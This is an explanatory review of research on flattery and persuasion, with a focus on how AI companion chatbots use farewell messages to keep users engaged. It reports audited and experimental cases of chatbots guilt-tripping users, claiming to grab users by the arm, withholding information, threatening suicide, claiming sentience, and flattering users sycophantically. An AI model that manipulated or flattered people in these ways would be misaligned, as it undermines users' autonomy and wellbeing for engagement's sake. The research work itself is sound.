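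In the model, people can easily spot a blatant compliment and know which way it biases their evaluation, but they have to guess by how much. They also have little reason to correct an evaluation that makes them feel good, and in a five-second rating they have no attention to spare to do so.

Petty and colleagues tested the model with a form of flattery. They had 120 students at Ohio State University read an interview with an official who had previously worked at the rival University of Michigan. In one version the official praised Ohio State's students as more engaged than Michigan's, and in the other he or she called them less mature. Everyone then read the official's speech in favour of compulsory exams for final-year students. Before asking for their opinion of the exams, the researchers told half of the students not to let their feelings about the speaker affect their answers.

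Without the instruction, students who read the praise favoured the exams more than those who read the insult (0.18 against −0.35 on a standardised scale), though the difference was only marginally significant. With the instruction, the order reversed slightly, mostly because students who read the insult became significantly more favourable, rising to 0.23. Those who read the praise fell only to −0.07, a drop that could easily be due to chance. A second experiment with 56 students had the same pattern. With the instruction, support for the exams rose from 7.21 to 11.64 among students who read the insult and fell from 10.57 to 9.29 among those who read the praise, though the fall was again not significant.

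These students seem to have corrected more readily for an insult than for a compliment. The evidence is suggestive at best, because neither experiment included a neutral speaker, and the praise may have had little effect, leaving little to correct. Petty and colleagues think the students may have expected a likeable speaker to influence them less, perhaps because they disliked the proposal anyway.

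The second experiment also produced an overcorrection. Some students learned that the exams might start the following year, so they had good reason to concentrate on the arguments. The speaker's manners made almost no difference to those who were not given the instruction. Those who were given it corrected for the manners anyway, and the rude speaker persuaded them more than the polite one.

Halfway through the study, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State team for the second year running. Students who took part after the match reported making little effort to set aside their feelings about the speaker, and the instruction made no difference to their answers. Petty and colleagues suspect that people do not correct for strong feelings they consider justified. Someone who thinks a compliment is true may likewise not correct for the good feeling it produces.

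### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose Denise would have rated an app's premium plan 4 out of 10 if the app had not complimented her. With the compliment, her quick rating is 7. She realises that the app is flattering her, guesses that the compliment added 2 points, and lowers her considered rating to 5. The compliment actually added 3 points, so she has corrected too little and her rating is still 1 point higher than it would have been without the compliment.

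Denise's inclination to subscribe is *wQ* + (1 − *w*)*C*, where *Q* is her quick rating, *C* is her considered rating and *w* is the weight on the quick rating when she decides. In this example, *w* is 0.1 when she has time to think and 0.6 when she is in a hurry or has half forgotten her doubts, and she subscribes whenever the result is above 5.5. All of these numbers are invented. The table adds two other versions of Denise, one who corrects exactly and one who corrects too much.

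| Points she subtracts | Considered rating | Time to think (*w* = 0.1) | Haste or delay (*w* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (too few) | 5 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| 3 (exactly right) | 4 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 5 (too many) | 2 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

With time to think, none of the three subscribes. In a hurry, the Denise who corrects exactly subscribes too, even though her considered rating is the same as it would have been without the compliment. The Denise who overcorrects never subscribes, but her inclination rises from well below the original 4 while she is thinking about the compliment to a full point above it once she stops, so the compliment ends up helping the company.

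### A separate attitude or an unfinished one

If *c* is the number of points Denise subtracts, then *C* = *Q* − *c*, and the formula for her inclination becomes *Q* − (1 − *w*)*c*. In this version, she has only one evaluation and applies part of the correction, 90% of it when she has time and 40% when she is in a hurry. Both versions always give the same number, so we cannot tell from ratings under time pressure alone whether people have two attitudes or one attitude and an unfinished correction.

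The second version resembles a rival theory, the MODE model, which Fazio first proposed in 1990 and Fazio and Olson describe in *The MODE model* (2013). In this model, behaviour is spontaneous or deliberate depending on people's motivation and opportunity to think. People store one evaluation, and their considered answer differs from their quick one because they have thought about it further.

Several of Chan and Sengupta's results fit this rival theory at least as well as their own. The hurried participants rated the store as more sincere, and judging a flatterer insincere is a large part of discounting. So instead of holding a favourable attitude alongside a judgement that the store was insincere, they may not have finished making that judgement. The hurried and unhurried ratings also came from different people, so the researchers inferred from a comparison between groups that the two attitudes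 coexist in one person. And if bad news about prices did not lower the quick attitude, five seconds may have been too short for people to take the news into account.

The coupon experiment is harder to explain as an unfinished correction, because three days is plenty of time to finish one. The result makes sense if people finished the correction but it later faded, as the tag idea suggests. This explanation requires the favourable evaluation to outlast the correction, but not a second attitude stored separately in memory.

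All of these theories allow Denise to see through a compliment, discount it and still be influenced later, but they differ on what would help her. She needs more time if her correction is unfinished, but if it fades, more time will not help unless she also has a reminder.

Attempts to replicate the best-known evidence for separate attitudes have failed. In *Of Two Minds*, Rydell and colleagues (2006) gave participants descriptions of a person behaving well, while negative words flashed too briefly to be seen consciously. Participants said they liked the person but scored negatively on the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from how fast people sort words and pictures. A team in 2018 could not reproduce this. *Of Two Minds: A registered replication* then reported two more attempts, with 593 people across four countries and three languages, and found overwhelming evidence against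 a split between what people said and how they scored.

This failure removes one of the more striking reasons to believe that people form quick and considered attitudes through separate processes. It does not refute the leaflet experiments, because flattery does not depend on words people cannot see.

Evidence about delay is mixed too. Ranganath and Nosek (2008) found that quick attitudes toward one individual spread immediately to similar individuals, while considered attitudes took time to do so, which resembles the coupon result. FORRT's *Implicit Attitude Generalization Occurs Immediately; Explicit Attitude Generalization Takes Time*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study and classes it as failed. The replicators found a similar pattern, but it did not meet the criterion they had set in advance.

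Payne and colleagues (2008) argued that quick and considered tests often give different results because their formats differ, as when researchers compare reaction times on a sorting task with answers to a questionnaire. Their work has had one successful and one failed replication, according to FORRT's *Why do implicit and explicit attitude tests diverge*. This common doubt about quick measures applies less to Chan and Sengupta, whose two groups answered the same questions and differed only in their deadline. But with that design, a five-second rating is still something people knowingly report, so it is not evidence of an unconscious attitude.

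There seems to be no direct replication of the leaflet experiments, which is a serious gap because the result is so widely repeated. Related studies offer partial support. Fogg and Nass's participants warmed to a computer whose praise they knew was empty, even with no deadline. In *When Flattery Backfires*, 167 people talked online with a brand's AI sales agent, which flattered them either a lot or a little. The more flattering agent seemed both warmer and less authentic, and both impressions affected people's attitude to the brand and their intention to buy. People can evidently like a flatterer's warmth while doubting its authenticity, and report both in an ordinary questionnaire.

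### When the compliment goes to someone else

Chan and Sengupta's later study of onlookers makes it less likely that the leaflet results arose simply because hurried people give kinder ratings. In four experiments, participants watched a salesperson in a clothes shop compliment another customer on her dress sense, and again some had to rate the salesperson quickly while others had time. Those who were hurried gave harsher ratings. Haste brought out people's first feeling, which was pleasure when the praise was for them and envy when it was for someone else.

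The researchers had the salesperson compliment the customer after a purchase, when there was no longer a sale to win, so that the compliment would seem sincere (HKUST, 2016). Onlookers still reacted badly at first, and more so when the complimented customer was similar to them, such as a student at the same university (*The price of envy*, 2013).

Praise that seemed sincere produced benign envy in onlookers, which makes people want to improve themselves, while praise that seemed insincere produced malicious envy, which makes them wish the envied person harm. Both kinds of envy were frustrating, and onlookers ended up disliking the salesperson and the customer who had received the compliment. So a quick reaction can be unfair to someone who has done nothing wrong, just as it can be too kind to someone who wants your money.

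Although the onlookers disliked the salesperson, they were more willing to choose a stylish, expensive pair of jeans over a cheaper, plainer pair, especially after a delay. Chan and Sengupta argue that by then the onlookers no longer connected their hostility to the salesperson with the purchase, but still wanted to feel stylish. In an article for Nanyang Technological University's *Flattery will get you everything*, they point out that a single compliment can influence two customers at once.

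This result complicates the rule that delay favours the quick attitude. The readers of the leaflet moved towards their quick attitude to the store over three days, but the onlookers moved away from their quick attitude to the salesperson. The two results are consistent if people's judgement of the persuader, whether suspicion or dislike, fades while the way the encounter made them feel about themselves lasts. Chan and Sengupta did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, a person could remember that a shop flattered her but forget that this was a reason to distrust it.

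## How guilt, curiosity and politeness hold people who object

The readers of the department store's leaflet came to like the store. But Denise finds her writing app's cancellation message ridiculous and keeps the plan anyway, so a warm feeling that outlasts her doubts cannot explain why. Researchers have studied a similar moment, when users say goodbye to companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant.

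Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School carried out the main study with Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp. In a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving, and people were more likely to do so after a longer conversation. When a user says goodbye, the company learns that they are about to leave while the app can still reply. De Freitas describes this moment as commercially exploitable in Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), the notice for a talk in April.

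### How the apps answered a goodbye

The researchers first audited six apps. After four exchanges in each chat, they sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", picked at random from a prepared list. They collected 200 replies per app. Two people sorted the replies independently and agreed almost perfectly.

Five of the apps were popular general companions. Of their 1,000 replies, 374 contained at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a mental health and wellness companion, and none of its 200 replies was manipulative. "The number was much, much larger than any of us had anticipated," De Freitas said in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

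The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The most common, in 128 replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In 79 replies the chatbot implied that leaving would hurt it, and in 74 it pressed the user for an answer. In 58 it hinted at something the user would miss. In 50 it used the language of physical restraint or implied that the user needed permission to go. In 12 it carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. These numbers add up to more than 374 because some replies combined tactics.

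The audit shows how the apps respond when a new user says goodbye after a few minutes. It does not show how often ordinary users get replies that pressure them to stay, because the researchers wrote the goodbyes and, on some apps, picked popular characters at random. The researchers also do not know why the chatbots reply this way. A company might have instructed its chatbot to pressure users to stay, or trained it on what keeps people talking, or the behaviour might have emerged in training without anyone noticing. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them.

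### Five messages in a controlled chat

To test whether such replies keep people talking, De Freitas and colleagues built a companion called Jessie on OpenAI's GPT-4. They randomly assigned 1,161 American adults to six groups, and each person chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes. A notice then told them that their required time was over and that they should send one of three goodbyes. Jessie answered five of the groups with a manipulative message taken from the audit and the sixth with a neutral goodbye. Everyone could then press an "End Conversation" button or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

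The table gives the averages for what people did after Jessie's reply.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 15.91 | 0.23 | 2.48 |
| Something withheld ("I want to say one more thing") | 97.79 | 3.60 | 17.39 |
| Restraint ("Grabs you by the arm") | 63.25 | 1.59 | 16.06 |
| Pressure to answer ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 55.11 | 1.46 | 13.83 |
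| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 43.10 | 0.98 | 10.52 |
| Emotional neglect ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 41.73 | 0.93 | 9.89 |

All five manipulative replies beat the neutral goodbye on all three measures. The researchers' best-known figure, that such messages raise engagement "up to 14x", refers to the rise from 0.23 messages to 3.60. The multiple is so large mainly because people who got the neutral goodbye sent almost nothing. The most effective message kept people for an extra 82 seconds and the least effective for an extra 26. The effect on the number of messages was very large for "one more thing" (*d* = 1.31) and small to medium for emotional neglect (*d* = 0.43).

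After the chat, participants rated on 100-point scales how angry, curious and guilty Jessie's reply had made them feel and how much they had expected to enjoy talking longer. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a message's effect on behaviour comes from a feeling it produces. They also read 250 of the conversations in which people had answered the manipulative message, 50 for each tactic, and coded whether people were polite, curious or negative or repeated that they were leaving. One reply could fall into several categories.

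### Curiosity about something withheld

"Before you go, I want to say one more thing" makes people aware that they are missing information. The economist George Loewenstein described this in 1994 as an information gap. People who notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know feel an urge to close it. Advertisers exploit the same urge when they hold back a product's name until the end of an advert.

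In the coded conversations, everyone who answered this message showed curiosity, often with replies like "Sure what is it?", and only 4.1% reacted negatively. Curiosity was much less common after the other messages, ranging from 23.9% for pressure to answer to 2.1% for emotional neglect. In the mediation analysis, curiosity explained some of the extra time, messages and words. The link was reversed after the emotional neglect message, and the researchers suggest that its neediness discouraged people from finding out more.

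De Freitas and colleagues repeated the test with a nationally representative sample of 1,160 Americans, who chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. "One more thing" again kept people talking, and the length of the earlier chat made no detectable difference. Curiosity averaged about 68 out of 100 after this message, compared with 50 to 52 after the neutral goodbye. Expected enjoyment was about 57 whichever message people received. The message therefore works even after a five-minute chat, and people do not stay because they expect to enjoy it.

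Curiosity explains less of the effect than these averages suggest. In this second experiment, reported curiosity accounted for about 6 or 7 extra seconds and a quarter to a third of an extra message. The same reply had added 82 seconds and more than three messages in the earlier experiment, so if its effect was similar in the new one, reported curiosity explains less than a tenth of it. The true share may be larger, because a questionnaire filled in afterwards measures a passing feeling only roughly. But people may also ask "what is it?" simply because that is how people answer someone who says they have something to tell them.

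Recognising this hook does not tell people what is being withheld. If Denise's app displayed "One thing about your last chapter before you go", she could know that a company had written the line to keep her and still not know what the thing was. Suspicion does seem to help, however. The April notice for De Freitas's talk reports that seeing a manipulative intent reduced the engagement that came from curiosity, a result missing from earlier versions of the study. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), the announcement of a webinar in August, repeats this and describes it as an important cognitive defence. Suspicion may have this effect because people who recognise the hook expect the withheld information to be worthless.

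That defence depends on people becoming suspicious. De Freitas told Laura Karpas, in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), that people are not very good at noticing manipulation when the hook is something they might miss out on. People more often see guilt and coercion coming and put up their guard.

### Anger that produces replies

Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but for none of the extra time. Angry people typed something short and left. The reply in which Jessie grabs the user by the arm provoked the most hostility. Of the people who answered it, 32.6% did so negatively, with remarks such as "Are you threatening me?", compared with 20.8% of those who answered the emotional neglect message. One participant wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

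Reactance made people want to leave, as expected, but many told Jessie off first. In the terms that Fransen and colleagues use for resistance, they were contesting the source and the tactic. Contesting in a chat window means typing, so the company's statistics record the user's resistance as engagement. This reverses the usual prediction about recognising manipulation, because the people who see it most clearly have the most to complain about.

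A single retort gains the company little in itself, but it gives the chatbot another turn. In at least one conversation, Jessie used the next turns for further appeals, such as "Don't I matter to you at all?"

### Politeness towards a machine

Of the people whose conversations the researchers coded, 42.8% answered politely. Politeness was most common after Jessie said the user was leaving too soon (55.3%) and after the emotional neglect message (54.2%). Even after Jessie supposedly grabbed them by the arm, 43.5% were polite. One person offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". Another made it clear that they were leaving but still told Jessie to take care.

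The researchers had told these people that they were talking to an AI, but knowing this may not matter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of current systems, describes an idea called Computers Are Social Actors, which Clifford Nass, who also worked on the flattering computer, proposed with colleagues in 1994. The idea is that people apply human social rules, including politeness and reciprocity, to computers even when they know that no person is there.

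Michal Luria, who studies chatbots at the Center for Democracy and Technology, makes the same point about today's users. She told Karpas that nearly all of them know they are talking to an AI, but that knowing this does not change how they respond. Many proposed American laws would require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human, and Luria thinks such laws are based on a misunderstanding of the problem.

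People also tend to stay polite whatever they think of the other party's motives. Most people who want to get away from a persistent street fundraiser still say "sorry, I'm in a rush", even though they know the friendliness is part of the job. The same may be true of users who soften a goodbye to a chatbot. However, De Freitas and colleagues inferred politeness from what people wrote and did not include it in the mediation analysis, so how much of the extra engagement it caused is unknown.

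Guilt did not explain any of the effect. The researchers had expected this, because guilt usually arises between people who are close, and participants had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes. But few people would readily agree on a questionnaire that they "felt like apologizing to the chatbot", and many participants did reassure it in the chat. They may have done so out of habit, without feeling guilty, or they may have felt guilty and been embarrassed to admit it.

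### Manipulative, but not always worth quitting over

The last experiment tested how these messages could harm a company. Another 1,137 Americans imagined using an app called Companiona and read a two-line exchange in which a user said goodbye and the chatbot replied. The five manipulative replies were the same as before, and the neutral one was now "Okay. That's all for now". Participants rated how manipulative the reply was, whether they would consider giving up the app, whether they would warn others about it, and how much the company deserved to be held liable or sued.

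People rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral one, but only three significantly increased their wish to quit the app. On a 100-point scale, that wish averaged 45.6 after the neutral reply, 73.8 after restraint, 70.0 after emotional neglect and 60.2 after pressure to answer. It averaged 47.9 after "You're leaving already?" and 43.0 after "one more thing", neither of which differed reliably from the neutral reply. Willingness to warn others followed the same pattern. "You're leaving already?" slightly raised one of the two ratings of legal responsibility, while "one more thing" raised neither.

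The message that kept people in the chats longest also did the company the least harm. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that such subtle tactics are the most tempting for firms. However, how manipulative people rated a message best predicted every kind of harm to the company, so the ratings did matter when they were high enough.

This result seems to conflict with De Freitas's remark that people are poor at detecting the "one more thing" tactic, since his own participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Both can be true if people detect the manipulation only faintly, or only when asked about it in a questionnaire. Someone asked to judge a two-line exchange for manipulation can notice it more easily than someone who has just been chatting and wonders what Jessie wants to say.

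### Did anyone stay against their will?

Because these experiments assigned people at random, they establish that the manipulative messages made people stay longer and type more. They give weaker evidence that people recognised the manipulation, objected to it and stayed anyway.

The people who rated the messages as manipulative were in a separate experiment and never chatted with Jessie. The chat experiment measured anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment but not perceived manipulation, so it does not show directly how many of the people who stayed recognised the tactic. At least some probably did, because somebody who types "Are you threatening me?" has plainly noticed something. The clearest cases of people who experienced the tactic and saw through it are a handful of participants in the chat study who found one another on Reddit. They described the goodbye as "clingy" and "possessive",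 and one compared it to a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

The participants had not chosen to leave, so those who stayed were not overriding their own decision. A notice told them to say goodbye, and some may have been happy to carry on. Paid participants may also suspect that an odd message is the interesting part of the study and wait to see what comes next.

In the coded conversations, 75.4% of the people who replied said again that they were leaving. The researchers describe this as a window of conflicted engagement, in which the chatbot gets another chance. But someone who writes "no really, bye" has not agreed to stay. It would be more useful to know how many people took back their goodbye. The coding also covers only people who replied, so the 42.8% who were polite are a share of repliers, not of everyone who received a manipulative message.

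The neutral goodbye also differs from the other messages in how much it invites a reply. "Goodbye and take care" ends a conversation and normally calls for a goodbye or nothing at all. "I want to say one more thing" opens a new topic, and most of the other messages contain a question or a protest that calls for some response. This difference may account for part of the gap between 3.60 messages and 0.23. A fairer comparison would be a friendly reply that invites an answer without manipulation, such as "Bye! Are you doing anything nice this evening?" If that also kept people for a minute, manipulation would explain less of the gap than it seems to.

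The messages can still do harm. They prolonged conversations that people did not report expecting to enjoy, and even a small effect matters when an app has millions of users. The experiments provide stronger evidence that a chatbot can keep someone who is saying goodbye talking for another minute than that it can stop someone who has decided to leave.

### Distrusted advice that people follow anyway

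An older set of experiments measured trust and compliance in the same people, which avoids the problem of separate samples. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain (2013) examined what happens when an adviser openly admits to a conflict of interest.

In the first experiment, 240 people took part in pairs at a research truck in Pittsburgh, one as adviser and one as chooser. The chooser picked one of two dice lotteries. Lottery A had better prizes, and 98% of people in a pretest preferred it. The chooser could see the prizes, so the adviser had no extra information to offer. Some advisers could win a prize only if the chooser picked the worse lottery, B. Half of these advisers didn't disclose this, and the others had to tell the chooser explicitly in writing.

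When the adviser recommended B, 53% of choosers followed the advice if they did not know about the adviser's conflict of interest, and 81% did if it was disclosed. Choosers who read the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice. But they also felt more uncomfortable about turning the adviser down and more pressure to help, and this pressure statistically explained the extra compliance. They did not think the advisers who disclosed were more honest, so they were not rewarding candour. When the researchers raised the top prize to a $50 voucher, disclosure increased compliance from 36% to 82%.

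Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect. People cross the street to avoid a beggar because they find it hard to refuse face to face. "I gain if you choose B" is meant as a warning, but it can come across as "please choose B". These choosers completed the first three of the four steps of a successful defence, since they noticed the influence, knew the motive and lowered their trust. They failed at the last step, acting on what they knew, because knowing the motive made it harder to refuse.

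In a later experiment in the series, 84% of choosers followed the bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, compared with 52% when they learned of it from the experimenters' instructions. Trust was equally low in both groups, which suggests that the information lowers trust and the personal contact creates the pressure. In another experiment, compliance was 92% when the adviser disclosed the conflict, 72% when a third party disclosed it with the adviser's knowledge, and 47% when the adviser did not know that the chooser had been told.

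Privacy also reduced the pressure to comply but did not remove it. When advisers had disclosed their interest and choosers decided in front of them, 88% followed the bad advice. The researchers let these choosers reconsider after the adviser had left, and 43% of those who had complied switched, which lowered compliance to 50%. Among choosers who decided in private from the start, 59% complied after a disclosure and 15% without one.

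The prizes were small, and many people will give up a chance of a gift card to spare a stranger disappointment. Some groups had as few as two dozen people, but the pattern held across five experiments. Sah and colleagues also argue that choosers were not simply being kind, because kind people would have had no reason to change their minds once the adviser was out of sight.

Refusing can also feel awkward because it can look like an accusation. A patient who declines to join a drug trial normally seems cautious, but may seem to be accusing the doctor if the doctor has just disclosed a payment from the manufacturer. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports four further experiments, three of them in medical settings, which found that people worry about this after a disclosure, even as they trust the advice less. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), a review of this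 research, notes that disclosure can also fail by making some people trust the adviser more, because they take the disclosed tie as a sign of expertise.

A chatbot that tells a user "Please don't leave, I need you!" is disclosing an interest in much the same way, and a user who leaves is refusing an open request. But this was the least effective of the five messages in the chat experiment. People may care more about a stranger's gift voucher than about a program that says it needs them, or the message may have had less effect because there was no one to disappoint. If the research on advisers also applies to chatbots, closing the window without saying goodbye would be the equivalent of deciding in private, because the chatbot would have no chance to ask for anything.

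### Guilt in advertisements and in long relationships

Research on guilt in advertising helps explain why the needy message did less well. Robin Coulter and Mary Beth Pinto (1995) showed working mothers advertisements with mild, moderate or strong appeals to guilt. Moderate appeals made the women feel guiltiest, while strong ones made them angry. Daniel O'Keefe later reviewed the experiments on guilt appeals and found that more explicit appeals aroused more guilt but persuaded people less. The two studies disagree about whether heavy-handed appeals produce more guilt, but both found that they provoke resentment or resistance. "I exist solely for you" is a very heavy-handed appeal, and a fifth of the people who answered it pushed back.

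People may still comply with a persuader who makes them feel bad. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people talk to one of eight chatbots that asked for charity donations. Each chatbot sounded either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. People who talked to a pessimistic chatbot felt worse, cared less about the cause and thought the chatbot less trustworthy and less competent, but they tended to give more. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The result resembles that of the distrusted advisers, but the evidence is much weaker because the chatbots' overall personalities made no significant difference to donations. People who trusted their chatbot more also gave more, whichever one they had.

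The chat experiments could hardly have detected guilt that builds up over months. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people, nearly all aged 18 to 25, who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. Some of the relationships had lasted more than a year, and participants said that in these the companion's need for care became a real burden.

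One 20-year-old woman's AI companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him, and did not believe her when she swore she did. She thought the platform might be using his unprompted messages partly to get her to chat. She still looked after him, explaining that he probably experienced time only through their conversations and might need her company more than she needed his. A 22-year-old man said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but that he was still deeply moved when she wished she could cook for him.

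Other participants tried to leave. One woman decided to delete her app after her exams because she no longer needed its support, but the companion's farewell made her doubt the decision. Another wanted to end things with a possessive character on Character.AI, who then threatened to kill himself. She knew he was not a real person, but the threat frightened her so much that she is now afraid to start another such relationship. Another user had based the character on a novel about someone with a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role rather than from company policy. A third woman, whose companion was jealous of her real boyfriend, began referring to the boyfriend as her "boy best friend" to avoid conflict.

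Karpas traces this kind of care back to the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy from 1996 with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Children and adults knew it was not alive but looked after it anyway. The sociologist Sherry Turkle said at the time that such objects push people's "evolutionary buttons", because people respond to being needed. A companion that remembers what its user told it last week and asks to be loved can prompt this response in many more ways.

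Chen and Hiniker's study cannot show how common such guilt is, because it had only sixteen volunteers, recruited because they had formed these attachments. People who dismissed a clingy chatbot after a day would not have qualified. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports correlations from real conversations. Conversations went on more than twice as long, on average, after a message expressing romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot had sent it. After a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, they went on more than 50% longer. Such messages may hold people, but someone already attached who intends to talk all night is also more likely to send and receive them.

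## Why some users notice flattery and accept it

Some people see that a chatbot is flattering them and are happy for it to continue. Denise, for example, could take "a rare ear for dialogue" as an honest assessment of her writing. She could also recognise it as sales patter, and then either turn the praise off or leave it on because she likes to read something kind before she starts work.

The company could hardly tell whether Denise believes the compliment or sees through it and enjoys it, since she would keep the app and rate it highly either way. Many experiments have the same problem. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted and preferred the models that distorted their judgement, but those people generally had not noticed any bias. To study people who knowingly accept flattery, researchers have to ask them what they noticed as well as what they liked.

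### Flattery that passes for politeness

For *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2026), Shi, Xiao and colleagues interviewed 34 regular chatbot users, aged 18 to 29, over Zoom. Each participant went through 11 scenarios in which a user wrote to a chatbot, and for each compared two possible replies, one with a manipulative tactic and one without. The interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, and defined the tactic for anyone who had seen nothing wrong. Participants then said which reply they preferred and how they would feel if they received it.

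In the flattery scenario, the chatbot made a very generous guess at the user's IQ. Only 17 of the 34 participants recognised this as manipulative. By comparison, 31 recognised simulated intimacy when a chatbot playing a Disney princess became sexually explicit with a 14-year-old. Thirty-one also recognised the manipulation when a chatbot slipped product recommendations into advice about sleep, and 29 did when a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor.

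The gap between 17 and 31 is partly due to the scenarios, since each tactic had only one. A sexually explicit message to a child would alarm almost anyone, while a flattering guess at someone's IQ would not. A mildly flirtatious chatbot might have gone unnoticed as often as the flattering one did. However, the interviewer had just asked people to look for manipulation, so they probably noticed more than they would in their own chats.

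Shi and colleagues suggest several reasons why people miss flattery. Users expect an assistant to be nice, so lavish compliments seem like ordinary politeness. Some focus on the answer and pay little attention to its wording. Others trust the model more than themselves. One participant, who gave herself the lowest score for understanding AI, said she would immediately assume the chatbot was right and that she was in the top 1 or 2% of the population. Across all the scenarios, however, people who rated their understanding of AI more highly were not consistently better at spotting tactics.

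Agreement can hide manipulation better than compliments do, because people tend to look for bias in those who contradict them. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, Steve Rathje and colleagues found that people thought sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and disagreeable ones were biased.

### Which flattery puts people off

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for measuring sycophancy when there is no correct answer to check against. Across three studies, 877 people each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers call facets.

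Uncritical agreement means supporting the user's viewpoint without questioning it. Obsequiousness covers excessive flattery, eagerness to please and trying to win the user's favour. Excitement means enthusiasm about the conversation. The table shows how closely each facet correlated with other opinions of the chatbot in the second and third studies. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

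| Facet | Trust | Intention to use | Perceived empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.07 | 0.34, 0.34 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.18, −0.23 | 0.09, −0.06 |
| Excitement | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.29, 0.32 | 0.45, 0.45 |

People trusted a chatbot less and were less keen to use it if they found it obsequious, but trusted it more and were keener to use it if they found it excited. Uncritical agreement made little difference to trust or willingness to use it, but chatbots that agreed uncritically seemed more empathetic.

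People seem to resist flattery when it suggests that the flatterer wants something. A user can enjoy "What a fascinating question, let's get into it" without wondering what it is for, because it is about the conversation. "You are one of the most perceptive people I've talked to" is about the user, and can make them suspect that the chatbot is trying to please them. An app designed to keep its users would therefore do better with enthusiasm than with compliments. Companion apps' farewell messages show a similar pattern, since those that hinted at something left unsaid kept people longest and annoyed them least.

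This interpretation needs some caution because the obsequiousness questions already mention motives. A person who agrees that a chatbot "prioritized getting in A's good graces" has noticed the flattery and attributed a purpose to it, so their lower trust is unsurprising. The excitement questions do not mention a motive, and excitement may not be very sycophantic. Chatbots that the researchers told to be agreeable and flattering scored far higher on obsequiousness than chatbots told to challenge the user (*d* = 1.85 in the second study), but only moderately higher on excitement (*d* = 0.46).

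The people who filled in the questionnaire were also reading other people's conversations, and onlookers tend to judge flattery more harshly than its targets do. Rehani and colleagues point out that sycophancy may be harder for its recipients to notice, because someone who thinks they are talking sense will regard agreement as appropriate. The recipient may therefore accept a compliment that a reader finds grovelling.

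Two kinds of sycophancy can also interfere with each other. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) describes a study by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang that distinguished between flattering users and adapting opinions to match theirs. They warned that sycophancy could lead people to trust a model beyond its abilities, but constant agreement can make an already very friendly chatbot seem inauthentic. This suggests that a chatbot with a plain manner could agree with everything a user says and arouse less suspicion than one that gushes.

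### People who see it and like it

Most people in Shi and colleagues' interviews who recognised a tactic disliked it. One called the flattering chatbot a "sycophant" and said it should tell users if a question was bad. Some had plans for dealing with manipulation, such as checking facts elsewhere or telling the chatbot to leave out promotion and flattery. Others thought users could do little except stop using the chatbot.

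A smaller group recognised the manipulation and preferred it anyway. Of the 25 people who recognised flattery, 8 preferred the flattering reply, compared with 1 of the 31 who recognised advertising in product recommendations. People were most accepting when a chatbot summarised a paywalled article without revealing its source, and 10 of the 19 who recognised this tactic preferred it. One of them admitted that it might be bad for society but said he personally preferred it.

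Shi and colleagues do not explain why this figure is 25 when 17 people spotted the flattery. The larger number may include people who agreed that the reply was manipulative only after the interviewer defined the tactic. Either way, the share who accepted flattery is very uncertain, since 8 people out of 25 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 52%.

People gave different reasons for accepting these tactics. One participant said she did not entirely believe the IQ estimate, but wanted an exact number and found a definite compliment more satisfying than a cautious answer. Another thought ChatGPT's flattery was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way", and regarded it as a courtesy that kept the conversation pleasant. He also thought a chatbot's unexpected personal questions could be enjoyable for someone chatting for fun. A third thought product links were convenient.

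In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the psychologist Anat Perry observes that people can see that a chatbot's comments are sycophantic and still feel good.

The same people could both accept and resist flattery, so neither response is a fixed trait. The participant who called ChatGPT's flattery harmless had also criticised the flattering reply in the IQ scenario for offering no real explanation. The participant who wanted an exact number is one of the study's clearest examples of knowing acceptance, but she noticed the manipulation only when the interviewer pointed it out, and said that it would otherwise have subtly influenced her.

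### Choosing the chatbot that agrees

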